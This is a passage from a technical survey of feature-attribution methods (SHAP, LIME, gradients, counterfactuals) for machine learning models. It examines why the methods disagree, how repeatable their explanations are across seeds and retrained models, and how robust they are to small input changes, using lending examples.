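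A small change in how an absent feature is treated can also change the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the same input and baseline. Integrated gradients assign the entire output of 1 to x₂, because x₂ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley formula assigns 1/2 to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both have left the baseline. But the paper reports Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, which the formula produces if an absent feature is dropped from the minimum instead of being set to 0. Sundararajan and Najmi comment that x₁ pushes the minimum up and x₂ pulls it down. That is a reasonable reading when absent features are dropped, but this is a different value function from the one that sets them to 0.

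### What a score implies about changing a feature

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, inferring from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would raise the score can be no better than guessing. People often read positive attributions this way.

The class consists of methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. Linear here means that if the model f is a sum of one-feature functions, feature j gets the same attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

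Suppose two lenders score applicants on savings alone. The applicant has £10,000, and the baseline is someone with no savings. The first lender gives half a point per £1,000. The second gives one point per £1,000 up to £7,500, then deducts one point for every further £1,000. Both give the applicant 5 points and the baseline none, so completeness requires an attribution of +5 to savings in both cases. Saving more would raise her score with the first lender and lower it with the second, but she can't tell from the attribution which would happen.

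Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this in their key theorem. For any feature, any behaviour of the model in a small range around the feature's current value, and any number, some model behaves that way near x while every complete and linear method gives the feature exactly that number. The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the small range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near x with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

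To prove the main theorem, suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether the output is rising or falling in a feature. Some rising model and some falling model have the same attribution, so she responds to both in the same way. If she answers "rising" with probability r, she is right with probability r about the rising model and 1 − r about the falling one. Her worst-case success rates on rising and on falling models therefore add up to at most 1, a total she could reach by tossing a coin. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model is sensitive to a feature at all, so an attribution of zero does not show that a feature is irrelevant.

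Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient doesn't have this weakness for small enough changes, because it depends only on the model near x. But for the same reason, it can understate a feature's effect over a larger change. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(z) = 1 − e^(−5z), with z = 1 and a baseline of 0. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at z = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out by then.

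A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead about the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. But they also describe a setting with very simple models, functions of the form axⁿ − x where a is drawn from a normal distribution, in which the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

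They then tested neural networks on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 inputs per network. For each feature, they checked whether the attribution indicated the direction that would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The tests used the size and sign of the score, as many people do, so the results are evidence against reading scores that way. They don't show that the scores are wrong as explanations of the difference from the baseline, which is what SHAP was built to explain.

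Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what you want to know, then testing it directly by running the model many times with the relevant feature changed. If an applicant wonders whether more savings would help, the lender can run the model with higher savings figures.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution method satisfying completeness and linearity can leave a user unable to tell how the model responds to a change, and this would be true even if every method agreed. Later summaries sometimes describe the theorems differently. Sarpong and Commey present them as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable, but SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity.

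### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey propose a principle for cases where two methods differ. The disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four things: the value function, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, and the distribution of perturbed inputs. Otherwise, it reflects the choices. They suggest checking in this order:

1. Both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
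2. They use the same value function and baseline.
3. The approximation error of each is known, from a comparison with a longer and more accurate run.

A researcher should report that attribution methods disagree in substance only if their definitions, reference points and all other settings match. A gradient and a SHAP score measure different quantities, so we learn very little from a mismatch between them.

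The principle is useful as a check but too strict as a general rule. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions and the features are independent, many methods that share a reference must agree. If those methods disagree, the model contains interactions between features, the features are dependent, or both. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this observation.

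Attribution scores can disagree because they treat interactions differently or because features are correlated. In an interaction, the effect of one feature depends on the others. A pure effect leaves interactions out by measuring what a feature adds when nothing else is known, v({i}) − v(∅). A full effect includes them by measuring what is lost when only that feature becomes unknown. The Shapley value counts them partially. For the lender's applicant compared with a random applicant, the pure, Shapley and full effects of her income are 3/8, 11/24 and 1/2. For her savings, they are 1/8, 1/12 and 0. Herbinger and colleagues prove that such differences consist entirely of interaction terms involving the feature. Correlation between features makes conditional and interventional attributions differ.

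GRANITE divides the input space into regions where the disagreement is small. In its toy example, f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The pure effect of x₁ is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. After a split on x₂, both effects are 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other. x₄ is correlated with x₃, and splitting on x₃ reduces the difference between the conditional and interventional effects of x₄.

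On real data, the program finds splits the way a decision tree does. It tries many cuts, keeps the one that most reduces the total disagreement, repeats this within each part and then removes the splits that achieved little. Herbinger and colleagues applied it to hourly bicycle rentals in Washington's Capital Bikeshare system. One important split was between working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, and other days, when they peak in the afternoon. With up to eight regions, 3% to 4% of the original disagreement between pure and full local effects remained, as did 11% to 16% of the disagreement between conditional and interventional effects. The results were similar for three types of model. The method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. Effects that change smoothly may need many regions, and a long list of regions is hard to read.

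Agreement also has a drawback. GRANITE compares an input only with others in the same region, so the reference point differs between regions. In the region of applicants who have both a verified income and a guarantor, the lender approves everyone, so every method gives the applicant's income, savings and guarantor a contribution of exactly zero each. These scores are correct as a comparison with the other people in the region, but they don't explain why she got the loan.

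## Rerunning the explainer and retraining the model: stability as repeatable output

Two runs of the same explainer can produce different explanations even when the definition, the reference point and the model stay the same, because many explainers estimate them from random samples. Strictly, repeatability covers only such reruns on a fixed model. Retraining changes the model being explained, so the new explanation may differ from the old one and both may be correct.

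### Where the random draws come in

LIME generates neighbours of x at random. An image divided into 50 patches has about a quadrillion on/off combinations, and LIME tries perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand of them. If the original model were exactly linear in these on/off variables, any large enough sample would give the same coefficients, as long as LIME applied no penalty for complexity. Real models are not linear, so each sample reflects different parts of their behaviour and the coefficients vary. LIME's cap on the number of features can magnify this variation, since a small fall in one coefficient may remove that feature from the explanation.

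The versions of SHAP that work on any model follow three steps:

1. Pick some subsets of the features, called coalitions, to treat as known. With many features, the program can't try every coalition and draws some at random.
2. For each coalition S, estimate v(S) by averaging the model's output over a set of background rows, which the program has usually drawn at random too.
3. Combine the estimates into attributions.

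The lender's applicant shows the effect of sampling in step 1. Compared with a person who has nothing, her savings and her guarantor each have an attribution of exactly 1/6, because each triggers the approval in one of the six possible orders. Three features don't need sampling, but suppose a program draws ten orders at random. With one seed, it might draw "income, savings, guarantor" twice and "income, guarantor, savings" once, giving savings a score of 0.2 and the guarantor 0.1. Another seed could just as easily reverse the two scores.

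The starting point changes with the random choice of background rows. Three eighths of all applicants would get a loan, but the share in a random sample of 100 rows typically differs from this by about five percentage points. The total that the attributions must add up to varies by the same amount.

Gradients and integrated gradients involve no random draws unless the program averages them over noisy copies of the input. However, the training seed affects every explainer's output because it affects the model. In a neural network, it sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. In a random forest, it determines which rows and features each tree uses.

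### Measures of repeatability

Write E(f, x; s) for the explanation that the explainer returns with seed s. The explainer is perfectly repeatable on f and x if E(f, x; s) = E(f, x; s′) for every pair of seeds. Sampled explainers rarely meet this standard, so researchers run them several times and measure how much the results differ:

- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two runs have in common, |T ∩ T′| / k. The closely related Jaccard distance is 1 − |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|.
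- Rank agreement compares the order of all the features. Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list.
- Coefficient variance is the variance of one feature's score across runs. To compare two whole lists of scores, researchers often use the straight-line distance between them, √Σ(φᵢ − φ′ᵢ)².

In 2022, Visani, Bagli and co-authors designed stability indices specifically for LIME that measure both how much the selected features overlap and how closely their coefficients agree.

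Comparing scores and comparing rankings can lead to opposite conclusions about stability. Suppose LIME gives four features scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.10. If the last two swap scores in the next run, the Euclidean distance between the runs is only 0.014, but one of the top three features has changed. If every score doubles instead, the distance is 0.39, but the ranking is the same. An applicant who receives only the top three features as reasons would see a change in the first case but not in the second.

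Some overlap also occurs by chance. Two random sets of k features out of d have an average overlap of k/d, so an overlap of 0.4 is about what chance would give for the top three of eight features, but far above chance for the top ten of 135.

### A test on security software

In an early comparison, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) tested six explainers on four neural networks. Two of the networks detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. They ran each explainer three times on the same inputs and averaged the overlap between the runs' top ten features, or top 50 for the network that reads an app's raw code.

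| What the network reads | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP | Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, listed properties | 0.480 | 0.421 | 0.257 | 1.000 |
| PDF files | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.411 | 1.000 |
| Android apps, raw code | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| Source code | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.440 | 1.000 |

LEMNA is a method related to LIME that fits a mixture of linear models. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the input features. LRP's calculations are fixed, like those of the two gradient methods, so it was certain to get a perfect score. The three methods that rely on random perturbations all had overlaps below 0.5.

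The low scores depend partly on how many samples the explainers used. An app's raw code can have about 520,000 features, but Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME and LEMNA 500 perturbed copies of each input, too few for a linear fit to determine that many coefficients. More samples should help, but LEMNA already took more than 11 minutes per app. The PDF network has only 135 features, and its overlaps of 0.30 to 0.45 were well above the chance level of 0.07. Even so, an analyst who looked at ten features would see more than half of them change between runs.

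### Five runs of SHAP

Hwang and colleagues separate the randomness of the explainer from the randomness of training. They start from a query Q, which consists of a dataset, a prediction task, a type of model, an explainer and an input. Each time someone trains a model and explains the input, the query produces one explanation. If φ and φ′ are two such explanations from independent runs, explanation multiplicity is present when

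Pr[ δ(φ, φ′) > τ | Q ] ≥ α.

δ measures the disagreement, τ is how large a disagreement has to be to count, and α is how often that has to happen. The experiments estimate the probability of a disagreement that counts, but don't set α to label individual inputs.

One seed controls training and another controls the background rows, so the researchers can vary either while holding the other fixed. They used four datasets:

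- German Credit, with 988 loan applicants.
- Diabetes, with 392 patients.
- ACS Income, with 45,960 people from a US survey.
- Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers, where the model predicts serious late payment.

They trained five types of model on each, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. For every test input, they ran SHAP five times with 100 background rows, a sample size common in SHAP's tutorials, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

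Hwang and colleagues judged whether a disagreement was large by comparing it with a random reference. For rankings, they shuffled one order of the features slightly in two different ways and measured how far apart the results were on average. For distances, they randomly divided a fixed total attribution of 0.4 among the features.

With the FT-Transformer and randomly drawn background rows, the top three features differed by more than the reference in 24% of comparisons on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Measured by distance, the differences exceeded the reference in 0% of comparisons, after rounding, for every dataset and model.

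The contrast is partly a result of how the references were set. For sets of three features, the Jaccard distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and the reference was below 0.5. The 24% to 49% is therefore the share of pairs of runs in which at least one of the top three features changed. The reference for distances was much harder to exceed. On Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a reference of about 0.125, but explanations from 100 random rows were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from an explanation based on all the training data. The changes in the top three still matter to anyone who receives a short list of reasons. When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them.

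Even the top-ranked feature sometimes changed between runs. For each input, the researchers found the feature with the highest average score over the five runs. With the FT-Transformer, this feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of individual runs on German Credit and Diabetes, but in only 70% on Give Me Some Credit. For 68% of the borrowers in that dataset, the top-ranked feature was not the same in all five runs.

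Alice, whose two runs had no top-three feature in common, is an applicant in the German Credit data. Her five runs gave these results for six of the features:

| Feature | Lowest and highest score | Best and worst rank | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account status | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
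| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

She is an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs, but she had none. The model gave a 94% probability that she was a bad credit risk, so the prediction itself was not borderline.

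Confident predictions can have unstable explanations. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions usually varied more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident predictions had less stable rankings for several types of model. This is possibly because all the attributions are small when a prediction is far from the borderline, so the gaps between them are small too.

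Whether the training seed or the explainer seed mattered more depended on the dataset. On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more, as we would expect when a model learns from only a few hundred examples. On the two larger datasets, rerunning the explainer changed the explanations more. A team that often retrains a model on a small dataset may therefore gain little from a more stable explainer.

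Using more background rows makes explanations more stable but doesn't always remove the variation. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of changed top-three sets from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows brought that share to about zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of the comparisons for the neural networks still differed with the full background. Its 16 features have 65,536 coalitions, and the program tried at most 1,024 of them, so sampling the coalitions still added randomness. More rows also take longer to process, and explaining the 9,000 test borrowers once, with 100 rows each, already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

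K-Means can produce repeatable explanations with less computation by replacing the background with a small number of cluster centres. The explanations then hardly changed from run to run. But for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly drawn rows. Across all model types, the figure for K-Means was 78% to 90%. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because some neural networks' outputs differed slightly between the sampled and full-background runs. K-Means explanations are repeatable, but they compare a prediction with the cluster centres rather than with the real borrowers.

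Hwang and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They examined backgrounds of 100 rows in much more depth than other sizes, and their references rest on chosen assumptions, so exceeding one doesn't show statistical significance or practical harm. The explainer seed also doesn't control all the coalition sampling, so they can't attribute every difference to the background rows. They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the range of each score and rank, as in Alice's table.

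### Equally accurate models

Even an explainer with no randomness can give different explanations after retraining. Suppose again that one feature copies another, so that x₁ = x₂ in all the data. Consider the models

f_c(x) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂),

one for each number c. The term in brackets is zero on every data point, so all these models make identical predictions there. Their gradients are (1 + c, −c). With c = 0 the gradient is (1, 0), so only x₁ matters. With c = −1 it is (0, 1), and with c = 10 it is (11, −10). No test on similar data can tell these models apart, however large the test set. More generally, if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, a model's outputs on that surface leave its gradient in the directions that point away from it undetermined.

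The training seed can determine c. Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ learns the target x₁ by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's feature. Because the two features are always equal, both weights change by the same amount. Training brings their sum to 1, but the difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its random starting value. If that difference is 0.6, the weights end at (0.8, 0.2). If it is −1.4, they end at (−0.2, 1.2), and x₁ appears to count against the outcome.

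A penalty on large weights removes this dependence on the seed, because (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares. When features are similar but not identical, the penalty's strength affects how evenly the model spreads its weights, so the explanation depends on a setting that someone chose.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports that penalty strength made a large difference to lists of important genes like those that studies publish. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. The average accuracy of strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet one gene, HMGCS2, was among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised models. These lists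 describe a model's behaviour over many patients, but they are built from the same kind of scores used to explain one prediction.

Averaging the models' explanations does not solve the problem. Bensmail simulated researchers who try a range of penalty strengths, average the results and report the top 50 genes. The reported list shared 41 genes with the closest single model, but where the researcher centred the range mostly determined which model was closest. The gene HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range. When a reconstruction of a published study was refitted on 20 resamples of its patients, even the closest model contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list. Laberge and co-authors (2023) instead propose keeping only the statements about importance on which all sufficiently accurate models agree, which gives a partial ranking with some features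 left unordered.

The preprint's first version, *EvoXplain* (2025), instead reported that the explanations of logistic regressions fell into two separate groups, each containing models from the full range of penalty strengths. That is hard to reconcile with the method, because training was deterministic, so each strength gave exactly one model per split. The current version describes explanations that change gradually with the penalty strength, which makes more sense. It also finds that multiplicity is not universal, since gradient-boosted trees trained with different seeds mostly had the same explanation.

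Models with similar overall accuracy can make different predictions. In an example from *EvoXplain*, two such models gave the same patient a 72% and a 4% probability of a malignant tumour, so we would expect their explanations to differ. Bensmail cites Brunet and co-authors (2022), who found that models with nearly identical overall performance can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision.

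*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), an unreviewed, single-author preprint, compares four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only test inputs to which all five gave the same label. In an analysis of 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of model pairs differed on at least one of the top three SHAP features, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. Among pairs of a tree-based model and the logistic regression, 87.6% differed on at least one. In the COMPAS data, for defendants whom both the tree-based model XGBoost and the logistic regression rated as high-risk, the main reason for the rating was prior convictions in XGBoost and age in the logistic regression.

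The 76.8% counts any change in the top three, including a swap between two features with almost equal scores. The models are also less equivalent than the preprint's term "prediction-equivalent" suggests. They agree on the label for a given input but may give it different probabilities, and the logistic regression was less accurate on average (79.2%, against 81.8% to 82.7% for the others). If two models gave the same output for every input, SHAP with the same background would give them the same attributions, whatever their type. So the disagreement comes from differences between the models' functions, and possibly also from differences in how the attributions were calculated. Thackshanaramana used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the logistic regression, and the two may not share a value function.

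Thackshanaramana argues that differences between explanations come from the type of model rather than chance in training. The main evidence is a control experiment in which two XGBoost models with different seeds always ranked the features identically, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of only 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for each tree, so the control probably compared two copies of the same model. In a more informative comparison, rank correlations fell below 0.5 for 10.0% of pairs of tree-based models, 6.7% of pairs of linear models and 40.1% of pairs with one of each. The figure for pairs of neural networks was 34.4%, so the type of model matters, but training can matter almost as much.

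For a single input, Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of available models. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. These cutoffs come from the same datasets as the test, so they may not carry over to other datasets.

Counterfactual explanations are especially vulnerable to retraining, because the smallest change that reverses a decision only just crosses the boundary. The applicant who was 12 points short needed £4,000 more in savings, at 3 points per £1,000. Suppose she saves the money, but the lender has retrained its model and savings now earn 2.8 points per £1,000. She gains 11.2 points and the lender rejects her again. If the lender had told her to save £5,000, she would have gained 14 points and got the loan. This safety margin protects her against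 small changes in the model, but she has to save more than the original model required. It protects her less if the new model is a different type and relies on other features.

### Repeatable without being accurate

A lender can make any explainer repeatable by fixing its seed. Alice would then get the same three reasons every time she asked, but fixing the seed would not bring them any closer to the true Shapley values. The lender could also try several seeds and keep the list it liked best.

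The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, where the bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true value. Running the explainer with different seeds reveals the variance, and averaging ten independent runs cuts it to a tenth, whereas fixing the seed hides the variance without reducing it. None of these steps reveals the bias, so K-Means can look reliable to someone who checks only whether the runs agree.

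Warnecke and colleagues also tested how well each explainer identified the features that the networks relied on. They removed the highest-ranked features one by one and measured how quickly the network's score for its original answer fell. On the source-code network, gradients were perfectly repeatable, while LIME had an overlap of only 0.446 between runs. Yet the score fell much faster when they removed LIME's features. The area under the curve was 0.571 for LIME and 0.856 for gradients, where a smaller area means a faster fall. Integrated gradients, which are just as repeatable as plain gradients, scored 0.574.

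## Defining stability as robustness to the worst small change of the input

A gradient explainer can give two nearly identical inputs completely different explanations, even though gradients gave the same explanation on every run in Warnecke and colleagues' tests. Suppose two credit agencies score each applicant and a lender uses the higher score, so that f(x) = max(x₁, x₂). For an applicant with scores of (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because a slight change in the second score has no effect. For an applicant with scores of (0.99, 1.00), the output is also 1.00 but the gradient is (0, 1). The inputs are 0.014 apart in straight-line distance and the explanations are 1.41 apart, so the explanation changes 100 times as much as the input.

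This gradient is therefore not locally robust. Measuring local robustness requires deciding which changes count as small, how to compare two explanations, what should happen to the prediction, and whether to consider the worst small change or a typical one.

### Building the definition

Worst-case measures of local robustness have this general form:

max D(E(f, x), E(f, x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and f(x′) equal or close to f(x).

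The neighbourhood of x is the set of inputs within distance r of x, so its shape depends on the choice of distance. Under the L∞ distance, every feature can change by up to r at the same time, so the straight-line (L2) length of the change can be far greater than r. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 1 is a change of 1 in L∞ but about 388 in L2. As with counterfactuals, the units of the features also matter.

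Whether an explanation counts as stable can depend on the radius r. The gradient of the max function changes at the line x₁ = x₂, which is 0.0071 away from (1.00, 0.99), so the explanation never changes with r = 0.005 but can change completely with r = 0.01.

D is the distance between two explanations. Researchers can measure it with the same measures they use to compare reruns, such as straight-line distance, top-k overlap or rank correlation, and these measures can disagree in the same ways.

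The condition on f(x′) excludes cases where the explanation changes because the decision did. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, require only that the label stays the same, so the model's score can still change a lot. For example, if a lender approves everyone with an estimated repayment probability above 50%, applicants at 95% and 51% get the same label. A stricter condition is |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ for some small tolerance τ. Even τ = 0 allows the flip in the max example, where both outputs are exactly 1.00. Subhash and colleagues point out that with no condition at all, a limit on the measure would make explanations insensitive even to input changes that alter the prediction.

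### Three published measures

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

L̂(x) = max ‖E(f, x) − E(f, x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within ε of x.

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit on how fast it can change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola look only at nearby inputs because there is no reason to expect very different inputs to have similar explanations. They want the explanations of nearby inputs to agree because an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant there, and because a user may want to use it as a simple substitute for the model near that point.

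For the gradient of the max function at (1.00, 0.99), the ratio approaches 200 for neighbours just across the line x₁ = x₂. If the output must stay at exactly 1.00, the ratio can approach 141. For inputs closer to the line, the ratio is larger, and it has no upper limit.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that the input changes should barely affect the prediction, but their formula doesn't include this condition. The maximum is also hard to find, because each call to an explainer such as LIME is slow and, for most explainers, a program can't compute the direction in which the explanation changes fastest. They therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial from the results of earlier ones. They allowed 200 calls per input for most explainers and 40 for LIME and SHAP. This search can miss the worst neighbour, so its result is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

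Small continuous changes make little sense for categories, such as the type of charge against a defendant. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose a finite-sample version, which takes the maximum only over inputs in a dataset X:

L̃(x) = max ‖E(f, x) − E(f, x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ in X within ε of x.

They applied the measure to about 600 defendants in the COMPAS data. It is quick to compute and compares only real cases, but the result depends on who happens to be in the dataset. A defendant with only one close neighbour may appear to have a stable explanation because there is almost nobody to compare him with.

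Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is

S(x, r) = max ‖E(f, x′) − E(f, x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The change in an explanation equals its Lipschitz ratio times the distance moved, which is at most r. Maximum sensitivity is therefore at most r times the largest ratio. In the max example with r = 0.01, this bound is 2 and the actual value is 1.41. Yeh and colleagues note that the ratio can be infinite for the gradient of a ReLU network, a common type of neural network built from units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The max function is a small network of this type, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Maximum sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions are bounded, but a low value doesn't rule out small, sudden jumps.

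Ghorbani and colleagues write the problem from an attacker's point of view. They look for the change δ that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label.

The solution is an adversarial perturbation, and the value of D at the solution measures how fragile the explanation is. I(x) contains the absolute values of the attributions, divided by their sum, so multiplying every attribution by ten does not change it. Reversing every sign does not change it either, so the measure would not detect a change that turned all the reasons for a decision into reasons against it. For D, Ghorbani and colleagues use rank correlation or the overlap between the top k features, which are closer to what a user sees than straight-line distance is.

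These measures depend on the explainer as well as the model. For the two applicants in the max example, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give attributions of (1.00, 0) and (0, 1.00), which flip as the gradient does. SHAP with the same baseline gives (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the explanations are no further apart than the inputs. SHAP changes little because it averages over the two orders in which the scores can appear, and either score alone can produce almost the whole output.

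### The worst neighbour and the average neighbour

If an explanation changes smoothly except at a few isolated points, a maximum reflects only those points. Subhash and colleagues describe an alternative by Bhatt and co-authors (2020), average sensitivity, which is the expected change for a random neighbour:

∫ D(E(f, x), E(f, x′)) p(x′) dx′,

where p is the distribution of the neighbours.

The worst-case change and the average change can differ greatly. For the max function at (1.00, 0.99) with r = 0.008, only 2.3% of the neighbourhood lies across the line where the gradient flips, so the worst-case change is 1.41 but the average change is 0.033. The average is the better guide for a lender that wants to know whether ordinary rounding errors in its data affect explanations. The worst case is more appropriate if someone may choose the error deliberately, or if the lender has promised that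 similar applicants will get similar explanations.

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average but tends to underestimate the maximum. In this example, 50 random neighbours would all miss the flip about 31% of the time, and the explainer would get a perfect score. The problem gets worse with more features, because a region like this one then makes up a smaller share of the neighbourhood. Maximum sensitivity is easy to compute by sampling, which Yeh and colleagues present as its main attraction, but a low sampled value is weak evidence of robustness to the worst change.

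### Robustness and repeatability

An explainer can be repeatable without being locally robust, and the reverse is also possible if we judge robustness by the average explanation over many runs. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Small input changes have little effect | A small input change can have a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Same explanation on every run** | The gradient of a linear model, which is the same everywhere | The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) near the line x₁ = x₂ |
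| **Different explanations between runs** | Sampled SHAP on a smooth model, averaged over runs | A counterfactual search with a random start, when two very different changes are almost equally small |

Random variation between runs can make an explainer look far less robust than it is. Let m(x) be the average explanation over all seeds and σ² the variance of a single run around it, added up over the features. If a program explains x and x′ with independent seeds, and the variance is the same at both, the average squared distance between the two explanations is

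‖m(x) − m(x′)‖² + 2σ².

As x′ approaches x, the first term goes to zero for a smooth explainer, but the second stays the same. The Lipschitz ratio divides the distance by an ever smaller input change, so it grows without limit. Suppose two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.01. This variation alone produces a ratio of about 0.1 for an input change of 0.1, about 10 for a change of 0.001 and about 1,000 for a change of 0.00001. A search for the highest ratio would mostly find very small input changes and seeds that happen to produce large differences. Maximum sensitivity doesn't grow like this, but it can't fall below the variation between runs, however small r is.

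The variation between runs therefore has to be measured first, by explaining x several times without changing it. Only differences clearly larger than this variation are evidence of poor local robustness. Using the same seed for x and x′ also removes much of the noise, but the result then holds only for that seed.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that explainers based on random perturbations, such as LIME and SHAP, were generally less robust than gradient-based ones. But they didn't separate the effect of changing the input from the effect of rerunning the explainer, so part of the gap may come from LIME and SHAP giving different explanations when rerun on the same input. They also used a smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP, which would tend to understate the gap, since a shorter search is more likely to miss the worst neighbour.

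Such mix-ups are easy because the terminology is inconsistent. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, use "stability" for the property that they call "robustness" in their other paper of the same year. Visani and co-authors' stability indices instead measure agreement between reruns. Yeh and colleagues call their measure "sensitivity", and lower values are better. In Sarpong and Commey's survey, "sensitivity" is a requirement for attribution methods that any feature that changes the prediction must get a nonzero attribution. An explainer can meet this requirement and also have low sensitivity in Yeh and colleagues' sense, and both are desirable.

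### Explainers that choose among several valid answers

When several explanations are valid, the one a program returns can change a lot while the set of valid explanations hardly changes. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least £10,000 in savings or at least ten years in the same job, and treats £1,000 and one year as changes of equal size. It rejects an applicant with £6,000 and 5.9 years, written (6.0, 5.9). Her nearest counterfactual is (10, 5.9), which means saving £4,000 more. It also rejects an applicant at (5.9, 6.0), whose nearest counterfactual is (5.9, 10), which means staying in the job for four more years. The applicants are 0.14 apart, but their counterfactuals are 5.80 apart, a ratio of 41.

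Yet either applicant could get the loan by saving more or by staying in the job, and for each of them one option takes a change of 4.0 and the other 4.1. In Günther and colleagues' terms, the set of admissible explanations may be stable even though the returned explanation is not. Two sets can be compared by their Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the closest member of the other. The options are (10, 5.9) and (6.0, 10) for one applicant, and (10, 6.0) and (5.9, 10) for the other. The Hausdorff distance between these sets is 0.1, which is less than the distance between the applicants.

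The stability of a set of counterfactuals depends on which ones it includes. If it contains only the nearest one, the set changes abruptly whenever the nearest one does. If it contains every input that the lender would approve, it is the same for all rejected applicants, so it is perfectly stable but gives no personal advice. A useful set lies between these extremes and might include every sufficient change to a single feature, or every counterfactual at most 10% further away than the nearest. A cutoff like this still causes jumps, though smaller ones, because an option disappears once it passes the limit.

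The set of sufficient reasons can also change while the reported reason stays the same. The applicant with a verified income, savings and a guarantor had two sufficient reasons for her approval. If her guarantor withdraws, only "income and savings" is left. A program that had reported this reason would report it again, so its output would look stable even though the approval now depends on her savings.

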